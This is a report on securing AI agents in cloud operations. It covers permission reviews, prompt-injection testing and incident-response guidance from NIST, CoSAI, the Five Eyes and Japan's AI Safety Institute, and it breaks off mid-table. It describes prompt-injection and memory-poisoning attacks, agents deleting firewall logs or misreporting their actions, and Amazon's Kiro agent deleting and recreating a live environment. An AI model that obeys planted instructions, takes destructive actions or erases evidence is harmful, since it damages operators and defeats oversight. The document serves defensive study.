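# AI agents in cloud security operations: permission reviews, attack testing and incident response

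## Cloud accounts, incident response and AI agents: the background

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions, such as calling a cloud service, as well as produce text. Companies run agents in the cloud to fix code, sort support tickets, reconcile invoices and restart faulty servers. These agents have permission to read and change data and systems, and much of what they read may come from people outside the company. Security teams have responded with two checks. In a permission review, they compare what an agent is allowed to do with what its task requires, and remove the excess permissions. In a prompt-injection test, they try to redirect the agent with hostile text and see whether it takes a forbidden action.

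Both checks add to arrangements that organisations built for people and ordinary software: the incident response plan, and the division of security duties between a cloud provider, a software vendor and their customer. Whether the checks change the outcome of an incident depends a good deal on how cloud access works and on what responders would have done anyway.

### Accounts, tenants and machine identities

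Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure rent out servers, storage and ready-to-use software. A customer's resources sit in a cloud account, called a subscription in Azure, which is administered separately and has its own identities, permissions and logs. AWS calls the account the foundational security boundary of its cloud and gives reasons for customers to have several.

Some reasons for using several accounts are administrative. Each account has its own line on the bill and its own usage quotas, and a company that buys another can take over its accounts intact. Other reasons concern security. A company that processes card payments can put everything the auditor must examine into one account. Developers can experiment in an account with no access to customer data, while the live service, which practitioners call production, runs in another under tighter controls. If an intruder or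 a bad configuration does damage in one account, the damage should not spread to the others, which AWS lists among the key benefits. The drawback is that during an investigation, the evidence and the administrators who can act on it may be spread across many accounts.

A tenant is usually larger than an account and holds one organisation's identity directory and data, kept separate within a provider's shared service. Microsoft creates one automatically when an organisation signs up for its cloud services. Many subscriptions can belong to one tenant, but under Microsoft's rules a subscription trusts only one tenant at a time. An identity that crosses between accounts may therefore still be inside the same company, but one that crosses between tenants has usually entered another company's environment.

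A machine identity is one used by software rather than by a person, such as an access key, a role or an Azure service principal. To give an agent access, an administrator might create a role, attach a permission to it, such as reading one storage folder, and let the server that runs the agent use the role. Microsoft gives almost exactly this setup, a server's role with read-only access to some storage, as its AWS example of an identity for software. When the agent asks for a file, its server presents a credential for the role, and the storage service checks the role's permissions and returns the file or refuses. The check does not cover why the agent wants the file, so an agent following an attacker's instructions passes it as easily as one doing its job.

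An AWS access key does not expire, so a thief can use it until somebody revokes it. AWS advises customers to have software use roles with temporary credentials instead. One piece of software may hold several credentials, and Microsoft says it is difficult to know when a software identity was created or when it should be revoked. A vendor can define an application once in Microsoft's system, and every customer tenant that uses it then has its own service principal, the local copy that determines what the application can do there. One vendor's application can therefore hold separate permissions in many organisations.

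Any of these identities may have a wider reach than its list of permissions shows. Its reach is everything it can read, change or delete, including by using other credentials it finds, and this is what matters in an incident. Suppose an agent has permission to read only one folder, but somebody has left an administrator's access key there. If the agent can use the key, it gains the administrator's reach. Roles that let an identity in one account act in another also extend reach, but an administrator sets those up on purpose.

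### The division of security duties

Shared responsibility is the division of security duties between a cloud provider and its customer, and it varies by type of service. For a rented server, AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes AWS responsible for the building, the hardware and the software layer that divides a physical machine among customers. The customer patches the server's operating system, maintains any software it installs and configures the firewall. According to AWS's server documentation, the customer also chooses the permissions of any role on the server. A company that runs an agent on such a server is therefore responsible for nearly everything a permission review would examine.

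With software as a service, such as hosted email, the provider runs the entire application. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* lists the customer as responsible for who uses the service, its own data, and its tenant's settings. The customer cannot patch the application or inspect the underlying machines, and in an incident it may have to rely on whatever logs and off-switches the provider offers.

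Microsoft lists data, endpoints (laptops, phones and other devices), accounts and access management as the customer's responsibility under every type of cloud service. For AI services, it also makes the customer accountable for mitigating prompt injection, which is awkward when the provider itself runs the agent.

### Incident response before agents

The reference for conventional incident response is Special Publication 800-61 from the US standards agency NIST. NIST (2025) announced Revision 3 on 3 April 2025, replacing a version from 2012. The 2012 version presented response as a cycle: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity, which provided lessons for the next round of preparation. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) explain why they moved away from this cycle in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity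 Risk Management*. When NIST drew up the cycle, incidents were relatively rare and narrow, and a separate team could usually resolve one in a day or two. Incidents are now frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months, so waiting until the end to draw lessons delays improvements.

Revision 3 organises incident response around the six Functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a general catalogue of security outcomes. Preparation in the old cycle corresponds to Govern (setting policy and roles), Identify (knowing one's assets and risks) and Protect (putting safeguards in place). Detection and analysis corresponds to Detect, and containment, eradication and recovery corresponds to Respond and Recover. Post-incident activity corresponds to Improvement, a category within Identify. Improvement also runs alongside detection and response, so a team can act on a lesson while the incident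 is still open.

For example, an intruder might use a stolen access key to copy customer files. Monitoring tools alert the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches for such signs, and an incident handler checks whether the incident is real and estimates how severe and urgent it is. Containment, the part of response that stops harm from spreading, might mean revoking the key and blocking the intruder's network traffic. Eradication means removing whatever the intruder left behind, such as a second account created for later use, and closing the hole that exposed the key. In recovery, staff restore damaged systems from backups they have checked for tampering. Handlers also have to look for the same signs on systems that nobody has reported, because a superficial search can leave the incident running unnoticed elsewhere, as Nelson and colleagues warn.

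Deciding when to shut out an intruder is harder than it looks, because watching the intruder yields evidence but also gives them time to break into something else. Deciding who may act is also harder than it looks. The organisation's leaders may reserve the decision to shut down a critical service, and a cloud provider or contractor may need advance permission to act for its customer. Nelson and colleagues say contracts should settle such matters beforehand, including what information the parties share and who may deactivate a service.

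In the legal definition that Revision 3 adopts, an incident is an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises information or a system "without lawful authority", or one that breaks or threatens to break the law, security policies or rules of acceptable use. A break-in with a stolen key clearly qualifies. The case is less clear when an AI agent deletes a database with permissions its owner deliberately gave it, and may depend on whether the owner had a policy against the deletion.

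Revision 3 has no provisions specific to AI agents. It mentions AI as one of several wider risks, along with privacy and safety, that should inform decisions during an incident. However, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, has written an incident response framework for AI systems.

### How an agent works, and how text can redirect it

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, offers a working definition in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*: a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. An agent works in a loop of four steps, as described in *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026). It plans, selects a tool, runs it and updates its working state with the result, then repeats these steps until it has met the goal, used up its budget or refused to continue. The model chooses each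 tool call based on text that includes the output of earlier calls, so an outsider who wrote some of that output may be able to influence the choice.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker enters the text into the agent as a user would, and indirect when the text is in material the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a ticket. Dehghantanha gives the example of a coding assistant that can browse the web and run commands. Its user asks it to find popular software projects and set one up. An attacker has added an instruction to one project's description file for any AI that reads it to download and run a program. The assistant may comply even though the user asked for nothing harmful, and the attacker doesn't need a password.

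Developers train models to resist such text and build filters to catch it. These defences reduce the danger, but in Dehghantanha's judgement they are not yet reliable, and operators should assume that a model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. If it does, the damage depends mostly on what the agent can access and do. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an injection that achieves little against a tightly confined agent with a few narrow tools could lead to data theft or unauthorised changes if the agent has broad access to files and stored credentials.

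In a permission review, the reviewer lists the agent's identities, what each is allowed to do and what other credentials the agent can reach, then has any access the task doesn't require removed. The practice is older than agents, and Microsoft already offers access reviews for service principals with privileged roles. Agents add a further concern. The Frontier Model Forum warns about combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An email assistant may have a good reason for each of these, but together they let a stranger obtain the contents of the inbox by sending the assistant instructions to forward them. A reviewer who approves permissions one at a time could easily miss this. One proposal for higher-risk uses is to forbid any agent to have all three, though this would make agents somewhat less useful.

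A prompt-injection test measures how readily an agent follows instructions from the wrong person. Testers plant hostile text where the agent will read it, give the agent an ordinary task, and count the runs in which it takes a forbidden action, such as sending a file to an outside address. The agent's actions matter more than what it writes about the hostile text, so Dehghantanha proposes an "Unsafe Action Rate" as one measure for judging these systems. Even if an agent resists all 300 independent attempts, its true failure rate could still be about 1% by the usual statistical rule of thumb. That estimate applies only to attacks like the ones tested, and a patient attacker will look for others.

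### Four situations under one name

The phrase "AI-agent incident" covers events with different causes. The Frontier Model Forum separates attacks on agents, accidental harm by agents, and the use of agents by attackers. Agents that go wrong during security tests are a fourth kind. Nelson and colleagues do not divide incidents this way or assign a team to each kind, so this report infers who would usually hear of an incident first from who is in a position to notice it.

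A hijacked agent is an organisation's own agent carrying out an attacker's instructions, typically because of prompt injection. The SOC would usually be the first to find out, through an alert about unusual activity by the agent's identity. The alert may come late because the credentials are genuine and each action may be within the agent's permissions. The only clue may be that the agent is doing things it does not normally do.

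An agent can also make a mistake with no attacker involved. It may misread a request, or choose a drastic fix for a small fault, and delete or change something people needed. The first sign is likely to be an outage or missing data, which is reported to whoever runs the production system. That could be a central operations team or the team that wrote the application, as AWS describes operating models of both kinds. The security team may find out later or not at all, especially if nobody is sure that the event meets the definition of an incident.

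An attacker-run agent is one that an intruder uses to carry out an attack. To the victim this is an intrusion, and the SOC would normally hear of it first, unless a cloud provider or security contractor has already seen the same activity at other customers. The victim does not control the agent and cannot review its permissions or test it for prompt injection. A more traditional permission review can still limit what the agent could do with a stolen machine identity.

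A test agent is an agent that people run in a security test or model evaluation and intend to keep within a defined scope. If it leaves that scope and enters another organisation's system, both organisations have an incident. The testers should be the first to know if they are watching the run live. Otherwise, the other organisation's SOC may well find out first, and the testers then learn of the incident from its complaint. Nelson and colleagues recommend a channel for complaints from outside parties who claim that one of the organisation's systems is attacking them.

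These situations can be hard to tell apart in the first hour, and they can overlap. An organisation under attack by someone else's test agent cannot immediately tell it from a criminal's, and an attacker-run agent might plant text to hijack one of the victim's own agents. Disabling the identity involved is a sensible early step in most cases. The differences matter afterwards, when responders must decide whether to search for hostile text, restore deleted data, look for an intruder's other entry points or call another company.

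### The two checks in the response cycle

In Revision 3, the closest match for a permission review is an outcome under Protect that calls for organisations to manage, enforce and review permissions on the principle of least privilege, meaning no more access than the task requires. Nelson and colleagues give it medium priority for incident response and add no recommendations specific to it. A prompt-injection test fits best under Improvement, where they give high priority to learning from security tests and exercises. On this reading, both checks are mainly useful before an incident begins. Their later uses in the table are plausible extensions of the NIST scheme that need to be checked against actual incidents.

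| Phase of the older cycle | Framework 2.0 Functions | Permission review | Prompt-injection test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect | Main use: cut the agent's permissions to what its task needs | Main use: find out whether hostile text can redirect the agent |
| Detection and analysis | Detect; Identify (Improvement) | Existing record of the agent's reach, for estimating the scope of harm | Earlier successful attacks, as patterns to look for in logs |
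| Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond, Recover; Identify (Improvement) | List of credentials to revoke; fresh review before the agent returns to service | No use in containment; repeat test before the agent returns to service |
| Post-incident activity | Identify (Improvement) | Wider review of agents with similar permissions | Hostile text from the incident, added to future tests |

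## Where published guidance places agent controls in incident response

Other bodies can organise agent controls under the six Functions in NIST's Revision 3. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), the most detailed attempt to do this, keeps the Functions unchanged and adds AI examples to each. Under Identify, an organisation lists its AI tools, prompts and data sources. Under Respond, it might switch to a safe earlier version of a model and revoke leaked keys. For incidents that don't involve AI, CoSAI refers readers to NIST.

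### CoSAI's playbooks and roles

CoSAI (2025) distinguished four levels of agent autonomy when it announced the framework. The lowest is the "perceptively autonomous" assistant, a term CoSAI does not explain. A reactively autonomous agent observes on its own but acts under human direction. A partially autonomous agent works independently but seeks approval for critical decisions, and a fully autonomous agent needs no human supervision. The level should matter to responders because it affects whether anyone approved a harmful action and whether they have an approval record to examine.

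CoSAI's containment advice depends on a system's architecture, not its autonomy. If a chatbot has a memory, responders reset the memory and isolate the session. If a system looks up documents before it answers, they quarantine the data source. For an agent, they disable tools, tighten authorisation and check that it has no more access than it needs. The advice would be the same for an agent that asks permission for every payment and one that never asks.

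Much of the framework consists of playbooks. A playbook is a prepared sequence of response steps, some of which software can carry out by itself. CoSAI uses a format called CACAO, from the standards body OASIS, which has eight playbook types:

- Prevention playbooks harden systems in advance.
- Detection playbooks look for known threats.
- Investigation playbooks establish the scope of a threat.
- Mitigation playbooks limit the harm, for example by isolating a system.
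- Remediation playbooks return systems to normal.
- Notification playbooks deliver alerts.
- Attack playbooks run authorised penetration tests.
- Engagement playbooks deceive intruders, for example with decoy systems.

A permission review would fit most naturally under prevention, and a prompt-injection test under attack, though CoSAI doesn't assign them.

A matrix marks which of 22 response activities a playbook must, should or may include for each of these playbook types. Matching signs of a known threat and restoring capabilities are compulsory for the relevant types, while restricting access is only recommended and disconnecting a system is optional. A responder who had never dealt with an agent would recognise all 22 activities. None of them concerns prompts, memory or an agent's tools, so anything specific to agents has to come from the steps inside each playbook.

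Five of CoSAI's six sample playbooks have the type "incident-response", which isn't one of the eight playbook types, so the matrix doesn't specify what they must contain. They also use a kind of decision step that isn't in CoSAI's own list of CACAO steps. A security team would probably have to convert them before its automation software would accept them, although CoSAI describes them as immediately usable.

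The table of roles for a security operations center (SOC) shows who does each task, who is accountable for it, and who gives advice or receives updates. Security architects define the structure of playbooks and are accountable for it. SOC staff build the steps and connect the playbooks to their automation software. They also maintain the automation's credentials, but IT operations is accountable for those. Product managers are accountable for the severity and priority ratings, which the SOC prepares.

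All of this concerns the upkeep of playbooks. A shorter table covers decisions during an incident. The incident commander is accountable for declaring an incident and for taking a model offline, while AI engineers do the work and lead the technical investigation. Neither table has a row for revoking an agent's credentials. This is a serious omission, because an attacker who has already copied a key can still use it after the model is taken offline.

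### A poisoned memory, from alarm to clean-up

Some agents store records of earlier tasks and consult them when a similar task comes up. In the memory injection attack MINJA, an attacker with only ordinary user access sends harmless-looking requests that lead the agent to save faulty reasoning. When another user later asks about the same patient or product, the agent retrieves the faulty record and treats it as an example to follow. CoSAI describes how this attack caused a medical agent to give incorrect reasons for treatment and a shopping agent to make manipulated recommendations to unrelated customers.

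CoSAI's playbook for attacks that plant bad entries in an agent's memory starts with software that monitors new entries for suspicious patterns, such as duplicates or a drift in meaning. If an entry looks suspicious, responders suspend access to that part of the memory and isolate the agent's session from users. They alert the AI security response team and send it a copy of the memory, the logs and the suspicious queries. Analysts compare the entry with earlier, harmless reasoning to confirm the attack. They then delete or relabel the bad entries, and reset or retrain the agent if the attack has affected its planning. Finally, they log the incident for audits and to improve detection.

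Comparison with another playbook in the same collection shows that the order of these steps is conventional. That playbook covers the kind of attack that hit the bank Capital One in 2019. The attacker exploited a badly configured firewall to obtain temporary AWS credentials, then used them to reach more than 700 storage containers and copy the personal data of over 106 million people. The firewall's role had more permissions than it needed.

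| Stage | Stolen cloud credentials | Poisoned agent memory |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Unusual calls to cloud services | Unusual entries in the agent's memory |
| Containment | Isolate the server and revoke its credentials | Suspend part of the memory and isolate the session |
| Internal alert | Cloud SOC | AI security response team |
| Investigation | Establish what data left, when and from where the attacker connected | Compare suspect entries with earlier reasoning |
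| Clean-up | Remove excess permissions from the role | Delete or relabel entries; reset or retrain the agent if necessary |
| Outside notification | Regulators and affected customers | No step |

The new steps all concern the agent itself. The memory playbook has no step for finding out what the agent did while it relied on the poisoned entries. That omission may not matter much if the agent only gave bad shopping advice. But if the agent also had a cloud role, it could have copied files or sent someone a key, and cleaning its memory would not undo either.

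The playbook for prompt injection has a similar weakness. The response depends on where the hostile text came from. If a user typed it, responders suspend the session. If it was in the agent's configuration, they take the agent offline. If it was in a document or web page that the agent retrieved, they filter or remove the document and leave the agent running. The playbook has no step for checking whether the agent had already obeyed the text. It ends when responders have alerted the SOC and logged the incident, so it doesn't cover recovery.

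CoSAI's general advice is better on this point. It advises responders to try to reproduce the attack and run red-team exercises, in which colleagues play the attacker, before a system returns to service. For agents, this testing amounts to repeating the prompt-injection test. Responders should then restore the service gradually under closer monitoring. CoSAI also lists least-privilege checks among the containment measures for agents, so a form of permission review is part of the response itself.

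The sample playbooks all assume an attacker. CoSAI has a category, "Rogue Agentic AI", for agents that take unexpected actions, such as closing a curtain when the user says "thanks", but it has no playbook for this category. A company whose agent deletes a database by mistake would have to adapt one of the sample playbooks or use its ordinary outage procedures.

### Evidence peculiar to agents

A cloud provider's log may show that a role deleted a file at 02:14, but it usually won't show what the agent had read beforehand or why it called the delete function. Responders cannot rely on running the agent again to find out, because a model may respond differently to the same input. CoSAI therefore wants organisations to keep the raw inputs and outputs from the start.

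| Evidence | What to preserve | What it can help establish |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The operator's standing instructions, their version history, and the user's prompt | Whether a user asked for the action or somebody altered the instructions |
| Retrieved documents | The documents the agent read, preferably as they were at the time | Where the hostile text was |
| Tool calls | The tool, the inputs the agent gave it, the result and any retries | What the agent did |
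| Model output | Raw responses, with the model's version and settings | What the model decided at each step |
| Memory | A copy made before clean-up | Whether the attack could affect later tasks |
| Delegation | Which agent started another, and what authority it passed on | Who set off the action |
| Session or trace identifier | The same identifier in every system's log | Which events belong to one task |

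Six of these come from CoSAI. The records of delegation come from *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies are concerned that agents can start other agents in ways their operators don't always see, so they want organisations to record each grant of authority and give it an expiry time.

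Responders still need conventional evidence, especially timestamps, identities, network traffic and the logs of any database or web server the agent used. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents may misrepresent their actions, and recommend comparing agents' reports with independent system logs.

Evidence is easy to lose during containment. CoSAI lists resetting an agent's memory as a quick containment measure, but a reset destroys the poisoned entries that an investigator would want to read. CoSAI therefore advises making forensic copies first. That may not be practical while an agent is deleting files, and suspending the memory is then safer than wiping it.

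An agent can also destroy evidence. In a hypothetical example from the Five Eyes agencies, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because it has broad permission to write files. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a human to approve any request to delete them.

Keeping all this evidence has drawbacks. Prompts often contain personal data, and the agencies warn that agent logs can be very large and repetitive. CoSAI recommends putting privacy controls on prompt logs and deciding at the design stage how long to keep them. A company that postpones this decision may not have the prompts it needs when its first incident occurs.

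### Guidance from the Five Eyes, Japan and NIST

CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the Five Eyes guidance on 1 May 2026. The agencies say organisations should handle AI security within established frameworks "rather than treating it as a separate or standalone discipline", because AI systems run on ordinary hardware, software and networks and face many of the same threats as other IT.

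The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners tell organisations to develop and test procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from the compromise of an agent, but provide no playbook. Most of their advice on incident response concerns preparation that would make a response easier. For example, they say each agent should have its own identity in a trusted registry, and organisations should refuse access to any agent that isn't in it. During an incident, responders could use the registry to see which agents exist and which identities to disable. The agencies also want an agent's permissions to be reduced automatically when it behaves unexpectedly.

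The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A company that already lets agents change production systems has gone beyond this advice and will need more detailed response plans than the agencies offer.

The *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's government-backed AI Safety Institute, proposes an "AI Incident Response System" (AI-IRS) that adds two criteria to the existing NIST process. Observability is how well staff can see what an AI system is doing and on what basis, and it concerns detection and analysis. Controllability is how precisely they can stop the part that has gone wrong, and it concerns containment and recovery. An organisation needs both, because it has only limited control if it can see a fault but cannot intervene, and it is likely to shut down too much if it can intervene but cannot find the cause.

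The institute illustrates this with a fictional manufacturer whose planning agent reads an outside report containing hostile text and orders an unauthorised shipment at night. In the bad version, the goods leave before staff notice. The developer insists that its model is working normally, the provider reports an "unexpected command", and nobody finds the cause. In the good version, an incident-response AI finds the abnormal command in the agent's logs and blocks the shipment while other work continues.

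The institute calls this second system "AI as an Incident Judge". It would infer the cause of an incident, choose the smallest part to stop and learn from the result. This could save time at night, when few staff are watching, but it is risky because the judge would have to examine logs that contain the hostile text. CoSAI warns that attackers may target AI tools used in forensic work. An organisation would need to review the judge's permissions and test it for prompt injection before it could safely let it stop anything.

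The institute's definition of an AI incident is more immediately useful. It defines one as unexpected behaviour that departs from ethical norms or safety standards and exceeds the risk an organisation or society will tolerate. This could cover an agent that deletes a database with permissions its owner gave it, a case that the legal definition in Revision 3 leaves unclear. The institute adds that many AI incidents first appear as ordinary security incidents, and that AI's part in them becomes clear only during analysis.

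NIST's own work on agents is less advanced. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, a NIST notice, defines a control overlay as a fully specified set of controls and guidance tailored from NIST's general baselines. NIST proposes five overlays, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. So far it has posted a concept paper, in August 2025, and an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, in January 2026. The project's current page is *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a name NIST gave it on 20 October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

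NIST has also consulted on a concept paper about agent identity and authorisation. An anonymous reference page, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, gives 2 April 2026 as the deadline for comments. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile deals more directly with incident response. In it, according to the AI Safety Institute, NIST calls on organisations to analyse model logs and suspend the autonomy of compromised AI systems.

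| Source | Place in the process | Who owns the controls | Force | Agents across several accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAI | AI playbooks within NIST's scheme | SOC, security architects and AI engineers, with duties split between provider and customer | Voluntary, and outside OASIS's standards track | Trace identifiers to connect logs from several services; no procedure for several accounts or tenants |
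| Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners | Part of existing security work | Developers, vendors and operators; each organisation names its own risk owners | Recommendations | Expiring delegations and unified logs of exchanges between agents; nothing specific to cloud accounts |
| AI Safety Institute | A layer on top of NIST's process | Executives, especially the chief AI and security officers | Conceptual reference | Proposes shared data formats and a common response protocol between organisations; nothing on cloud accounts |
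| NIST overlays | Additions to an existing catalogue of controls | Not settled for agents | No agent overlay to follow yet | Proposes a multi-agent overlay, with no procedure for several accounts |

All of this guidance is weakest in the last column. A trace identifier, for instance, is useful only if every account records it and the investigator has permission to read every account's logs. CoSAI says contracts should define incident roles across cloud services, model providers and the software that coordinates agents, but it gives no sample wording and doesn't discuss who may revoke an agent's access in someone else's tenant.

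### One response process or two

None of these bodies proposes a wholly separate response process for AI. CoSAI comes closest, arguing for AI-specific playbooks. It describes responders to an ordinary breach as isolating systems, patching vulnerabilities and restoring backups, but an attacker who just asks an AI chatbot the right questions may leave nothing to patch. SOC staff may also know little about an agent's memory, and the AI Safety Institute expects that teams unable to locate a fault will shut down an entire system when stopping one component would be enough.

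Incidents with no attacker strengthen the argument for separation. CoSAI's executive summary lists biased decisions and declining accuracy as types of AI incident. A SOC has little to contain in either case, and the people who built the system are better placed to correct it. CoSAI is inconsistent about bias, since it elsewhere puts fairness and bias outside the project's scope.

For security incidents, though, a separate process is a practical problem because somebody would have to decide which process applies before anybody knew the cause. Suppose a purchasing agent with a poisoned memory has found an administrator's key and sent it to an attacker. The first alert concerns strange use of the key, so the case goes to the SOC. Its staff revoke the key, rebuild the agent's server and restore the memory from a backup that includes the poisoned entries. The agent may then leak the replacement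 key. An AI team working alone might have cleaned the memory but left the attacker with a working key.

It is better to have one incident with one commander, who can call on AI engineers and use their playbooks, than to split the work between two teams. The SOC may want to wipe a server that the AI engineers want to keep for its evidence, and somebody has to decide. CACAO already allows for this arrangement, because one playbook can start another. A memory playbook could start the playbook for stolen credentials whenever the agent had cloud access, although none of CoSAI's samples does so. A complaint about biased output can stay with the AI team unless there are signs of tampering.

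None of these documents reports that an organisation has used its advice in a real incident or rehearsed it in an exercise. Four of CoSAI's five case studies cover research on attacks, and the fifth covers the Capital One breach, which happened six years before the framework came out. The Five Eyes and Japanese scenarios are hypothetical. CoSAI recommends quarterly discussion exercises and suggests ways to measure progress, such as checking whether handoffs between teams make incidents last longer, but it gives no results for any of them.

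## Permission reviews: the Amazon Kiro outage and a runaway accounting agent

Incidents with no attacker are good cases for judging permission reviews, because the harm depended largely on what the agent had permission to do. Such incidents seem to be common. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a count by the data security vendor Cyera, covers 344 cases between September 2023 and May 2026 in which agents damaged an organisation, and 188 of them involved no outside attacker. Cyera worked from public reports, so the proportion may be quite different among incidents that companies did not disclose.

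### The AWS interruption of December 2025

Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, can write code and change live systems. On 20 February 2026 the Financial Times linked it to an AWS outage, and Reuters summarised the story the same day in *Amazon's cloud was hit by two outages involving AI tools in December* (2026). In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers had let Kiro change a system that customers use. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate" the system's environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Financial Times relied on four people familiar with the matter, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

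In a reply published the next day, Amazon said the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customer had inquired about it. Amazon called the interruption brief but gave no duration, so the 13-hour figure comes only from the newspaper's sources. Both descriptions could be fair, since 13 hours is a long outage but few customers would notice losing a cost-reporting tool in one region.

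Kiro was using an engineer's permissions. Amazon told The Stack that the engineer had a role "with broader permissions than expected". The Decoder adds that Amazon's AI tools had the same level of access as a human operator, and that no second person had to approve their changes. The role allowed Kiro to delete the environment, so its deletion request went through.

Amazon says it has since added numerous safeguards, but it names only one, mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. If a colleague approves an engineer's access for the afternoon, an agent working under that engineer can still delete things during that time without further review. Requiring approval for each destructive change would mean that someone read the words "delete and recreate" before the agent acted.

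The Financial Times also reported a second outage, which The Decoder links to another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". AWS wrote an internal report on the cause of the December interruption but never released it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, so outsiders cannot resolve the dispute.

### Misconfigured access or AI

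Amazon attributes the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon also told the Financial Times that AI's involvement was a coincidence and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Much of this argument is sound, because a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment, and a narrower role would have stopped both the person and the agent.

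The argument against Amazon's account is that the agent apparently chose the deletion itself, whereas an experienced engineer asked to fix a fault in a live service would rarely start by deleting it. A senior Amazon employee told the Financial Times, in remarks quoted by The Stack, that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". Kiro requests authorisation by default, but that doesn't help Amazon much, because either the engineers had turned the request off or somebody approved the deletion. Amazon didn't specify which in its published reply.

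A similar argument broke out in March over outages on Amazon's shopping site. According to press reports cited by Fortune (2026), internal documents had named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting about them. The deletion might have been a correction or an attempt to avoid embarrassment. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that its systems had let a user error "have broader impact than it should have". It had explained the December event in a similar way.

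Amazon and its critics are mostly describing different parts of the same event. The role made the deletion possible, and the decision to let an agent work unattended made it more likely. A permission review covers the role, so it would have been worthwhile on either account. It might not have prevented the interruption, because software that deploys other software often legitimately needs to delete and recreate environments, and a reviewer might have kept this permission. In that case, only an approval step would have helped. A prompt-injection test would have been irrelevant because there was no hostile text. AWS still had to restore the service by ordinary means, and it has not published how it did so or why it took as long as it did.

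### The accounting agent

The second incident involved thousands of small actions rather than a single destructive one like Kiro's. In a September 2026 report, Mandiant (2026), Google's incident response and security consulting business, described an accounting agent that got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive API calls (requests from one program to another) in less than an hour. The calls cost about $50,000 and the episode disrupted live business transactions, according to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. That works out to over 250 calls a minute at a little more than $3 each.

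Churchill (2026) gives more detail in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, though he is retelling Mandiant's case and writes for a company that runs its own agents. In his account, a global financial services firm had asked the agent to reconcile anomalies in its ledger. The agent encountered a corrupted null value (a null marks missing data in a database), and the formatting tool it called to handle the record failed. The agent then repeatedly tried to force a correction, and each attempt produced more paid calls.

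The agent also had direct read and write access to the firm's billing databases. Churchill argues that the agent needed only to read the ledger and at most propose changes, and that write access allowed a loop to disrupt real transactions. That is plausible, but thousands of calls in an hour could also have slowed a shared database or used up a quota that other software depended on, which would have disrupted transactions even if the agent had been unable to write anything.

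Removing write access would therefore have reduced the possible damage to the ledger, but the bill would have been much the same. The agent presumably needed to make paid calls to do its job, and no single call was improper. The firm had not limited how many it could make. A $500 spending cap would have stopped the agent after about 150 calls, well within the first minute.

Churchill also says that no amount of adversarial testing would have caught the fault. This is true of tests with hostile text, but an ordinary test might have caught it if the tester had given the agent a damaged record, made the formatting tool fail, and checked whether the agent gave up.

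### Listing the agents and their owners

A permission review starts with a list of agents, and many organisations don't have one. In Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), the March edition of the same series, consultants report that the application registries they looked for in AI projects generally did not exist. Some business units had "carte blanche" to deploy AI tools without vetting by the IT department. Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse* reports that 29% of employees have used unsanctioned agents at work. The survey respondents were data security professionals rather than a cross-section of employees, so the figure is a rough indication.

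Asking each department to list its agents will find only those that people are willing to disclose. The reviewer can find others by tracing the things an agent needs, such as machine identities, keys for AI services and model use charged to the cloud bill. The search should include credentials for products the company no longer uses, because a vendor key that nobody had retired was involved in the Barracuda incident of November 2026.

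For each agent, Microsoft recommends recording who owns it, what systems and data it touches and how it behaves. The owner should be a named person rather than a department, and should be able to explain what the task requires. The list can also expose accounts created by intruders, since no one in the company would own them. Attackers who break into cloud accounts to use AI models at the victim's expense sometimes create extra accounts to keep their access, and one disguised such an account as an internal billing optimisation tool, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026).

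### Comparing permissions with use

Once the reviewer knows which identity an agent uses, they must work out its effective permissions, meaning what the identity can do after all the rules are combined. These can be hard to determine from any one place. In AWS, a policy on a storage folder may give access to a role whose own policy doesn't mention the folder, while an organisation-wide rule may forbid something the role's policy allows. In Azure, a permission granted for a whole subscription applies to every resource inside it. The reviewer must also trace roles that give access to other accounts.

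The reviewer then compares the result with the logs. Suppose a company has an agent that matches invoices to ledger entries and suggests corrections, which a clerk applies. The company and the permission names are invented, but the decisions are typical.

| Permission | Logged use in 90 days | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| invoices:read | Daily | Keep |
| ledger:read | Daily | Keep |
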